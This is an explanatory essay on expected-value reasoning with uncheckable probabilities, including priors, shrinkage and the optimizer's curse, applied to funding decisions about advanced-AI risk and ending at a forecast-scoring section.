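# Expected value with probabilities that cannot be checked, and its use in arguments about advanced AI

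## What is expected value when nobody can check the probability?

Expected value is a single figure for an option whose outcome is uncertain. To get it, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value. Take a game that pays £30 when a fair die lands on six and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 1/6 × £30 + 5/6 × £0, or £5. No single roll pays £5, but a player who pays £4 per roll and keeps playing will almost certainly come out ahead, by about £1 per roll. Anyone who doubts the 1/6 can check it by rolling the die six thousand times and counting the sixes.

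Insurers, regulators and charities do the same calculation for events that nobody can repeat six thousand times. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) say the most straightforward reading of that definition is probability times severity, summed over the possible harms, though they think this is insufficient. Many arguments about advanced AI also rely on this kind of calculation. A small chance of an enormous catastrophe or benefit, multiplied by its size, comes to more than a drawback that everyone can see. The probability is usually somebody's judgement, and there may never be a record that shows whether that judgement was any good. People disagree about whether the result should then be given less weight.

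The values in the sum can be something other than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells a 1738 example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in which a lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats for anyone who holds it, but a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper can't. Decision theorists therefore replace money with utility, a number for how strongly the chooser prefers an outcome, and call the weighted sum expected utility.

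The same entry works through a walker's choice about an umbrella. Carrying it has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. If the chance of rain is 60%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. At 50%, the options tie. So the walker can choose well without an exact forecast, as long as she knows whether the chance of rain is above or below 50%.

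### Frequency and degree of belief

There are two main accounts of what p means in the formula. On the frequency account, it is a proportion, such as the share of births that are male or of rolls that land on six. Such a probability can be checked by counting, but the account has difficulty with events that happen only once. If a coin is tossed once, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however biased the coin is. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through infinite series of trials, accepted that single events have no probability in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes him as holding that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person.

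That is hard to accept. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* describes the first heart-transplant patient, whose surgeon gave him a 70% chance of survival when there had been no such operations to count. The surgeon's estimate presumably meant something. Even where records exist, they don't settle which group of past cases (which reference class) to count. A man's chance of reaching eighty differs depending on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors.

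On the rival account, a probability is a degree of belief, also called a subjective probability or credence. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked this out in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did so independently a few years later. In de Finetti's simpler version, a person's probability for an event is the price, in pounds, at which they would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

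Prices of this kind must be consistent with one another. Suppose a man values a £1 ticket on one horse at 30p, a £1 ticket on a second horse in the same race at 30p, and a £1 ticket on "either horse wins" at 50p. A bookmaker sells him the two separate tickets for 60p and buys the combined one from him for 50p. If either horse wins, the man collects £1 and owes £1, and if neither wins, he collects and owes nothing, so he loses 10p in every case. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a person is safe from every Dutch book exactly when his prices obey the laws of probability. Credences that obey those laws are called coherent.

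People may love or hate gambling for its own sake, and a pound means more to some than to others, so Ramsey showed how to recover both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences alone. If the walker doesn't mind whether she takes the umbrella or leaves it, and her utilities are the ones above, she must be treating the chance of rain as 50%.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the most influential version in 1954. His theorem concerns a person whose preferences among options obey certain axioms. One axiom is that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, roughly, is that someone who would choose A over B if they learned that it will rain, and also if they learned that it won't, chooses A over B before learning either. If a person obeys all the axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities that, together with a scale of utilities, always gives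 the option they prefer the higher expected utility. The person therefore acts as if they were maximising expected utility, even if they never calculate it.

The case for expected utility depends heavily on this theorem when probabilities can't be checked. The other standard defence is that maximising expected utility does best in the long run, which doesn't apply to a catastrophe that happens only once. Critics of the theorem object that the same preferences also fit descriptions that don't use probabilities, so it isn't obvious why the probabilistic description should be privileged.

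Savage's axioms also leave open which probabilities a person should hold, and that gap matters more here. One person can put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people at 1 in 10, another at 1 in 10 million, and both can obey every axiom. The expected number of deaths is 100 million for the first person and 100 for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this kind of theory as a minimal account of rationality that doesn't address which beliefs are reasonable.

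Ramsey thought a person's probabilities should be more than coherent. He imagined someone who habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, and said that this person's confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. Forecasters now call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration, and measuring it requires many similar cases with known outcomes.

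When there is no source for a probability, an old proposal is to spread belief evenly over the possibilities. But there are several ways to do this, which can give different probabilities, and ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer one. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about them. The chance that the next cube has a side under half a foot is 1/2 if we spread belief evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes.

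### Risk and uncertainty

The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes had already argued, in books published in 1921, that some probabilities cannot be expressed as numbers. Knight used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities, as with dice or a large set of fire-insurance policies. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) summarises his "uncertainty" as covering cases where one can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and thought that most such relations have no numerical value. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive these relations, and that betting would yield the numbers anyway.

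Whether Ramsey's reply works depends on what a betting price shows. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, set out the rules of de Finetti's game, which require the bookmaker to quote a price on every event, without the option to decline. So Knight's uncertain cases get numbers because the rules require them. A forced price may still guide someone's choices consistently, but it is weak evidence that they know anything about the event. Outside the game, people do decline to bet, or will buy a bet only at a price well below the one at which they would sell it. Some theorists represent such people's beliefs with a range of probabilities instead of one number.

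Decision theorists now mostly use the word ambiguity for what Knight meant: uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Carpenter and colleagues think the most capable AI systems pose a further problem, since many of the harms that might follow from them are ones nobody has yet imagined. To use the formula at the start of this section, one has to list the outcomes before assigning them probabilities. One can add "something else" to the list, but its probability and value would both be guesses.

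### Four ways for a probability to be uncheckable

A probability is uncheckable when no available record of outcomes can show whether it was well judged. This can happen in four ways, and several may apply to a single estimate.

The event may be unique. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if an event has never happened, a frequentist, who relies on observed frequencies, may put its probability at zero, while a Bayesian, who updates a prior credence on evidence, will put it above zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases gives an event that has failed to occur in 98 successive years a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in the next. Gasiola and colleagues also worry that a company that wants a low risk score has reason to prefer the frequentist reading and to collect very little data. Still, uniqueness is the mildest of the four obstacles, because others can score a forecaster who has put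 probabilities on three hundred elections, even though each election is unique.

The outcome of a forecast may be known too late to inform a decision. A ministry that must settle its budget by March cannot wait until 2100 to learn whether a catastrophe forecast for this century took place.

An event may leave nobody alive to check whether its probability was right. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. His stake can't have measured how strongly he believed the world would end, because he could never have collected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* makes the general point that the price of a bet reflects the chance that the event happens and the prize is paid. In the formal system that Flaminio and colleagues build, a proposition that the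 bettors could never settle gets a degree of belief of zero for the purposes of choice. That rule seems right for bets, but it would be a strange one for a safety programme, whose benefit is that people stay alive, whether or not anyone can ever verify what would have killed them.

Last, the outcome may lack a precise definition. De Finetti insisted that something is an event, in his sense, only if the parties have agreed in advance on what would verify it. Everyday forecasts often fail this test. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for 40% of today, and on the second reading some rain is close to certain. Gasiola and colleagues find the same ambiguity in AI regulation. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one in a million chance of causing harm, independently of the others, but there are ten million conversations. The chance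 of at least one harm is then above 99.99%. People can define an event precisely if they make the effort. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a scenario that a US government programme put to insurers, which specifies a car bomb with 15,000 curies of caesium-137 at a given Atlanta street corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday, down to the wind speed. A probability for that scenario would at least be about something definite, though it would still be an estimate for an event that has never happened.

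None of this makes a claim unfalsifiable, which is a different defect: a claim is unfalsifiable when no possible observation would count against it. "The incumbent will win" concerns a unique event, and the count on election night can refute it. "There will be a nuclear war before 2100" is refutable too, only not soon. "Everyone will be dead by 2100" would leave nobody to confirm it, but any person eating breakfast in 2101 would disprove it. A vague forecast of "catastrophe" comes closest to the defect, because its author can keep moving the line, but once somebody fixes the line it is as open to refutation as the others. What escapes checking in these cases is the number attached to the claim. If someone gives nuclear war before 2100 a probability of 3%, neither a war nor its absence shows that 3% was the wrong figure. (Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific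 theory, comes up again in connection with predictions about AI.)

### Two programmes

An invented example helps compare the methods that follow. A funder can spend its budget on only one of two programmes. Programme K saves 1,000 lives for certain. Programme S lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill one billion people. The funder's best estimate of the reduction is 1 in 100,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 10,000. Each life counts equally, so value is the number of lives saved.

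| True reduction in probability from S | Expected lives saved by S | Lives saved by K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the estimate) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Plain expected value favors S by ten to one. The break-even point is a reduction of 1 in a million, so the funder only has to know whether the true reduction is above or below that.

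The estimate will be hard to check. The catastrophe would be a unique event, possibly decades away, although several billion people would survive to see whether it happened. The larger difficulty is that S is supposed to change the probability of catastrophe, and history will run only once, either with the programme or without it. Even if history could be replayed, and the chance of catastrophe without S were 1%, it would take something like 800 million replays with the programme, and as many without, to distinguish a difference of 1 in 100,000 clearly from luck.

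Spreading belief evenly doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on the scale used, as in the cube factory example. If belief is spread evenly over reductions from 0 to 1 in 10,000, there is only a 1% chance that S falls below break-even. If it is spread evenly over powers of ten, from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, that chance is about two in three.

The funder still has to choose, and on Ramsey's and Savage's approach, the choice implies a credence. A funder who cares only about expected lives and prefers S is acting on a credence that puts the reduction above 1 in a million, even if nobody has written that figure down.

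### Five meanings of "discounting"

People who distrust the case for S often say that its expected value should be discounted. They may mean any of these:

- Correcting the estimate: the funder replaces 1 in 100,000 with whatever figure seems credible after allowing for the errors that such estimates usually contain.
- Penalising ambiguity: the funder keeps the estimate but marks S down because the true figure could lie anywhere in so wide a range.
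- Ignoring tiny probabilities: below some threshold the funder treats a probability as zero, however many lives are at stake.
- Demanding justification: the funder gives S little or no weight until its advocates produce evidence, or at least a method, behind the figure.
- Refusing to give a number: the funder declines to put any probability on what S would achieve, and chooses on other grounds.

Only some of these responses break with expected-utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts imprecise probabilities and unbounded value among the four main challenges to the theory. A penalty for ambiguity responds to the first, and a threshold for tiny probabilities responds to the second. Correcting the estimate is consistent with the theory, because a funder who does it is still maximising expected value with a better estimate.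 The funder would have to cut the estimate for S to less than a tenth of its size before K had the higher expected value.

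## Does doubt about an estimate lower its expected value?

Suppose the funder grows less sure about S. An adviser persuades it that S has a 90% chance of achieving nothing, and a 10% chance of cutting the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The expected number of lives saved is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (1/10,000) × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000

The funder had the same figure when it thought S would cut the probability by 1 in 100,000, so the extra doubt has not changed the expected value. Similarly, suppose one coin is fair and another is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Someone who wins £1 if a single toss lands heads has a 50% chance of winning with either coin, although they know far more about the first.

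Doubt does matter if the funder can resolve it before spending the money. Suppose a study could establish whether S works. Nine times in ten, the funder would learn that it doesn't and choose K, saving 1,000 lives. One time in ten, the funder would choose S and save an expected 100,000. The average is 10,900 lives, compared with 10,000 from choosing S without the study, so the study is worth up to 900 lives.

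If no such study is possible, only the average matters. A person may dislike bets whose odds are in doubt, which economists call ambiguity aversion, but that dislike doesn't change how many lives S would save on average. Anyone who thinks doubt counts against S on the numbers alone has to show that 10,000 is the wrong average.

### Flawed arguments and tiny risks

The average could be wrong in either direction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Strictly, the report supplies the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To get the probability that matters, readers have to allow for the other case:

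P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Here X is the catastrophe, and the upright bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The second product is then 1 in a million. The first is about 1 in a billion, so the total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a sound argument and a 1 in a billion event.

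A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw doesn't seem too high a guess. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing, which estimates that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all scrutinised papers as closely as the top journals do. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. Many such errors wouldn't overturn a conclusion, and errors may be rarer in physics than in medicine, but physicists also make mistakes, even when the stakes are obvious. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

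The figure for the other unknown in the formula, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, is harder to defend. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only 2 in a billion. One of the paper's own cases, in which a flaw turned out to be harmless, suggests that it can be low. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a planet-destroying form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their reasoning took about thirty steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to 0.3%. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and found that the risk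 was under 1 in a trillion per year, well below the original limit.

Still, nobody can use extremely small probabilities without some view about how likely the safety argument is to be flawed and how likely disaster is if it is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may imply that figure if the physics is right. Holding it as an overall credence would require near-certainty that no relevant mistake exists, or that no mistake could matter. Ord and colleagues calculated what would keep the collider's expected death toll under 1,000, with 6.5 billion people alive. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of that quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below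 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, though they admitted they had little idea what the right figure was.

Doubting an argument moves an estimate towards what one would have believed without that argument. Doubt raises the estimate in these cases only because the report's figure is so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt would lower a very high estimate for the same reason. It also lowers the estimate for S. Suppose the funder thinks there is a one in ten chance that the argument for S is sound, and would otherwise expect a programme of this kind to save 100 lives. The expected value of S is then 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 1,090 lives, slightly more than K's.

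### Picking the best-looking option

A funder that compares many programmes has a further reason to expect disappointment. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose ten options are all worth zero, and each estimate is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 (about two-thirds of such errors are smaller than 1 in either direction). The highest estimate will be 1.54 on average, but the chosen option will be worth zero. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 0.85 with three.

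*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that this holds generally. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that really is best, and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Because the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate for the option that really is best averages zero. The average overestimate for the option that looks best must therefore be zero or more.

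For programmes like S the effect could be large. If a funder assesses ten worthless programmes, each with an error of 10,000 lives, the best-looking one will appear to save about 15,400 on average. Luck alone could therefore easily produce an estimate of 10,000. The same problem arises when a funder assesses only one proposal, if someone else selected that proposal because it looked best.

The curse weakens when the options really do differ, because the best one is then easier to identify. By how much it weakens is something Smith and Winkler first got wrong. They had simulated three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, and reported an average disappointment of 0.22. A consultant, Tim Nieman, spotted a mistake in the simulation, and a one-page notice, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), raised the figure to 0.54. (It is a small example of the model error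 that Ord and colleagues had in mind.)

Shared errors also weaken it. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, choosing the highest adds no further bias. Suppose a funder ranks ten programmes against the same catastrophe and bases every estimate on one guess at its probability. An error in that guess will raise or lower all ten estimates together, so it will have little effect on the ranking, but it will greatly distort the comparison with K, whose 1,000 lives don't depend on the guess.

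The problem gets worse when some options are much more uncertain than others. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* offers readers a choice of ten boxes of coins. One is labelled 50, and that label is exact. The labels on the other nine may be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45 coins, so a reader who picks the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than one who picks the box labelled 50.

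*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates the same thing with charities. Fifteen "grounded" programmes and fifteen "speculative" ones had true effects drawn from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. Estimates for the grounded programmes had errors of 50 lives, and those for the speculative ones had errors of 200. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the grounded programme with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the speculative programme with the highest estimate. However, the simulation assumes that speculative programmes are no better on average and no more varied in their true effects. People who favour speculative programmes usually believe the opposite, and a simulation cannot show who is right.

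Using intuition instead of a spreadsheet doesn't help, because informal comparisons between charities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation, as Coverage Critic (2019) observes. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, meaning what one expected before measuring. A statistician's blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describes a paper the statistician co-wrote that proposed much the same Bayesian remedy a year after Smith and Winkler and has been cited three times in twenty years.

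### Karnofsky's correction

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for applying this remedy to charitable giving in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was answering people who multiplied rough guesses together and took the product at face value because they thought it was as likely to be too low as too high. One of them, the philosopher Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, who now publishes as William MacAskill, had written that for a donor who isn't averse to risk, uncertainty counts against a programme only if the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

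But even if an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low for any given true value, the true value may not be equally likely to fall above or below a given estimate. Toby Ord, commenting under Karnofsky's post, used the example of an IQ test. Someone scores 150, in a population with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The test is as likely to score a person too high as too low. But far more people have a true score of 140 than of 160, so among those who score 150, more have been scored too high than too low. The best guess at this person's next score is therefore below 150.

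For bell-shaped (normal) distributions the size of the correction follows in a few lines. Let θ be the true value of a programme. Before seeing any estimate, the funder's beliefs about θ form a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The estimate x equals θ plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Bayes's rule multiplies the two curves, so the updated belief in a given θ is proportional to

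exp[−(θ − m)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(x − θ)² / 2σ²]

The product of two such curves is another normal curve, whose mean is at its peak. The peak is where the two pulls balance:

(θ − m) / τ² = (x − θ) / σ²

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the error is small compared with the spread of the prior, so the funder can take the estimate nearly literally, and it falls towards 0 as the error grows, until the estimate hardly counts. In titotal's simulation, the weights are 0.8 for the grounded programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. After titotal applied these weights, choosing the programme with the highest corrected estimate beat every other strategy.

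For S, suppose the funder thinks that programmes of this general kind save 100 lives on average for the same budget, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The estimate for S is 10,000, with an error of 10,000. The weight is 1,000² / (1,000² + 10,000²), or 1/101, and the corrected estimate is 100 + 9,900/101, or about 198 lives. K saves 1,000, about five times as many.

Karnofsky also concluded that, beyond a certain point, larger claims have lower expected value. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is as large as the estimate itself, so that an estimate of X could easily be 0 or 2X, the formula gives X/(X² + 1). For a claim of 10 that is about 0.1, and for a claim of 1,000 it is about 0.001. This result depends on the error growing in step with the claim. If the error stayed fixed at 10, the corrected value would be X/101, and larger claims would have higher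 expected value. Karnofsky's assumption is reasonable for a stranger who invents numbers. But when somebody has built an estimate from evidence, the error should be investigated, and it need not be as large as the estimate.

He thought errors in his own field were very large. GiveWell's follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for aid.

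Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates, and said that maximising expected value is fine if one calculates it correctly. He and Karnofsky disagreed about how to make the adjustment. Ord and colleagues had allowed for a 90% chance that the reasoning in their own paper was wrong, which lowered their revised risk from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure. Karnofsky objected to this kind of allowance because someone who says "there's a 99.99% chance I'm wrong" sounds very cautious but still counts a ten-thousandth of an estimate that can be as large as they like. Ord replied that his method was consistent with Bayes's rule, and that the right prior in such cases isn't normal or log-normal.

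### Bell curves and long tails

The funder's figures support Ord's point about how much this matters. Both calculations started from an expected 100 lives without the argument for S, but giving the argument a 10% chance of being sound produced an estimate of 1,090 lives, while the normal formula produced 198. Under the normal prior, a programme that saves 10,000 lives is almost ten standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of around 1 in 10²². A funder who adopts this prior has therefore almost ruled out such programmes before considering any evidence.

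If the effects of programmes differ by factors of ten or a hundred, a log-normal prior may fit better. On such a prior the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, so very large values are rare but still plausible. Suppose the median programme saves 100 lives and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so that about two-thirds of programmes save between 10 and 1,000. Suppose also that the error in the estimate for S has a standard deviation of a factor of ten. On a base-10 log scale, the prior median is 2 and the estimate of 10,000 lives is 4. The prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, so each gets half the weight, and the corrected figure is 3, or 1,000 lives.

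That is the new median, however, and expected value uses the mean. In a log-normal distribution the mean is higher, because the rare large values add more than the small ones take away. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of one half, measured in powers of ten, and the mean is

1,000 × exp[(ln 10)² × ½ × ½] ≈ 3,760

Even after a correction that removed more than 60% of it, S's expected value is nearly four times K's. S's median equals K's 1,000, so S is as likely to do worse than K as to do better. Its higher expected value comes from the small chance of an enormous success.

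The comparison slightly favours S over K, because a log-normal prior with a median of 100 has a mean of about 1,420. On that prior, the average programme of this kind would beat K before any estimate was made. Lowering the median to about 7 brings the prior mean down to 100, the same as the normal prior's, and the corrected value of S is then exactly 1,000 lives, a tie with K. The standard deviation of this prior is about 1,400 lives, not far from the normal prior's 1,000, so most of the gap between the corrected values of 198 and 1,000 comes from the shape of the curves.

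| What the funder assumes before seeing the estimate | Corrected value of S, in lives | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 1,000 | 198 | K |
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 3,162 | 1,000 | Tie |
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 10,000 | 5,050 | S |
| Log-normal, median 7 (mean 100) | 1,000 | Tie |
| Log-normal, median 100 (mean 1,420) | 3,760 | S |
| 10% chance the argument is sound, otherwise 100 lives | 1,090 | S, narrowly |

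The estimate is 10,000 in every row. A sensible person might make any of these assumptions, and they discount S by 50% to 98%. The log-normal rows also exclude the possibility that S does harm, since a log-normal value can't be negative. At the other extreme, the first row implies a 46% chance that a programme of this kind causes a net loss of life.

titotal notes that long-tailed true effects make the curse milder, but long-tailed errors make it worse. Someone who believes that a few programmes are thousands of times better than the rest has a reason to trust high estimates more, unless they also believe that a few estimates are thousands of times too high. When the programmes are speculative, it is hard to hold the first belief without the second.

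### Who chooses the prior?

The owner of a beer-ranking website chooses how much to adjust the ratings of beers with few reviews. Karnofsky describes how BeerAdvocate treated every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore got about 3.97, and one with a hundred got about 4.88. The site did not explain why it used ten. Karnofsky believed that it had once used a larger number, and that the change had moved lesser-known beers above mainstream ones.

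A choice like this can greatly change estimates for charities. David Barry, another commenter, supposed that a published estimate of $100 per life saved came from the best 5% of charities in its field, and calculated the field's typical cost from that. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost is about $4,500 per life. If they differ by a factor of 10, it is about $260. He thought GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed roughly about how large this spread is, although neither had said so.

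Ben-Haim asks of the Bayesian remedy, "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions, here the priors and error distributions). Ideally they would come from records of past programmes with known results, but as titotal says, where such records exist the uncertainty is usually small already. Karnofsky mostly couldn't point to a source for his. He thought his intuition drew on more reference classes than he could list, and that writing down a formal prior would make his judgements worse. He admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe, which is a serious problem when a funder has to justify its choice to people with different intuitions.

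A reference class is harder to choose when a technology has no precedent. One could compare S with all charitable projects, with all efforts to make new technologies safer, or with past attempts to prevent catastrophes that had never happened. Nobody knows what any of the attempts in the last group achieved. Even if no reference class applies, it doesn't follow that the funder should take the estimate as it stands, though some people draw that conclusion. In the formula, the weight on the estimate approaches 1 only as the prior becomes infinitely wide, so that saving a billion lives seems no less likely in advance than saving a hundred. That is a very strong assumption to make without data. Karnofsky similarly argues that even a handful of one's own past actions, with known results, is some evidence of how much actions usually accomplish.

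It would be just as mistaken for the funder to ignore the estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning against the launch. The paper argues that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to them when doing nothing is also a choice. The funder is in that position because turning S down means funding K.

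Even when people can't agree on a prior, they can check whether someone applies the correction to every option. K's figure stayed at 1,000 lives only because the example stipulates that K saves that many for certain, and real health programmes have no such guarantee. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the benefit that a much-disputed trial found for deworming by 0.13. If K's figure rested on similar evidence, the same multiplier would reduce it to 130 lives, fewer than the 198 left for S after the harshest calculation.

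Someone who shrinks estimates of catastrophe because nothing like it has ever happened should also shrink estimates of the cures and economic growth that advanced AI would bring, if those too are far beyond anything on record. A person who supports S and uses speculative figures for what it would prevent should shrink those figures too. But people tend to ask for a prior when they dislike the conclusion. Ord and colleagues expect this kind of bias in risk assessments, both from advocates who want to find safety and from protesters who want to find danger.

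### What Karnofsky did next

One argument Karnofsky opposed in 2011 was that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support, because any imaginable chance of success would be enough. Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote out the mathematics for him. In the comments, Amodei named asteroids and nuclear war as the main existential threats he took seriously, and he doubted he would ever face a real choice between a charity working on such threats and one working on poverty.

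Five years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now considered the risks from advanced AI much more important. He had assumed that experts had good reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to explain them. He stopped believing this as he got to know people who worked on AI and saw how they received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He also wrote that he had become less attached to work with measurable results and quick feedback, partly because of what he had learned about the history of philanthropy.

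The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that by 2023 Holden Karnofsky was narrowing his focus to the transition to advanced AI. He then left Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he had co-founded, to work on AI risk at the Carnegie Endowment, and later joined Anthropic. According to the summary of a 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible.

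His stated reasons for this change don't require him to retreat from the argument of 2011. Learning that the experts had no hidden rebuttal gave him evidence about AI, which he could put through the same formula. His weaker attachment to measurable work is closer to a change of prior, because it means giving a higher probability to large successes that nobody could have demonstrated beforehand.

Some critics think the correction was still too strong. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* criticises Open Philanthropy for still centring its thinking in 2020 on a median date for human-level AI about thirty years away. It also objects to Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 5% risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which it attributes to multiplying together the probabilities of too many steps. Neither estimate has yet been shown to be wrong, because the median date was about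 2050 and a 5% risk is compatible with catastrophe either happening or not.

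## Can forecasters' skill be measured on questions about AI catastrophe?

Nobody can check a 5% estimate of catastrophe against the outcome, but a forecaster who has judged hundreds of other events well may deserve more trust on this one. If the people who estimate the risk from AI had such records, the funder would know which figures for S to shrink a little and which to shrink a lot.

### Keeping score

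Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 90% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones. The first is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days to which she gave 30%. The second isn't, because it rained on all of his 90% days and none of his 10% days, but his forecasts are far more useful because they distinguish wet days from dry ones. A good score has to reward that ability as well as calibration.

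The Brier score averages (f − x)² over all the forecasts, where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The cautious forecaster gets (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10, or 0.21, and her colleague gets 0.01.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event probability f receives a penalty of −ln f if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The same two people average 0.61 and 0.11 under this score. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

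Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. If the true chance is q and someone says f, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

Nobody can avoid the first term, and the second is zero only if f equals q. The second term also shows why mistakes about tiny probabilities barely affect a forecaster's record. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01 to the average penalty, while forecasting 1% when the true probability is one in a million adds only 0.0001. In an expected-value calculation, however, the first error inflates the result by a fifth and the second multiplies it by ten thousand.

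### F and G

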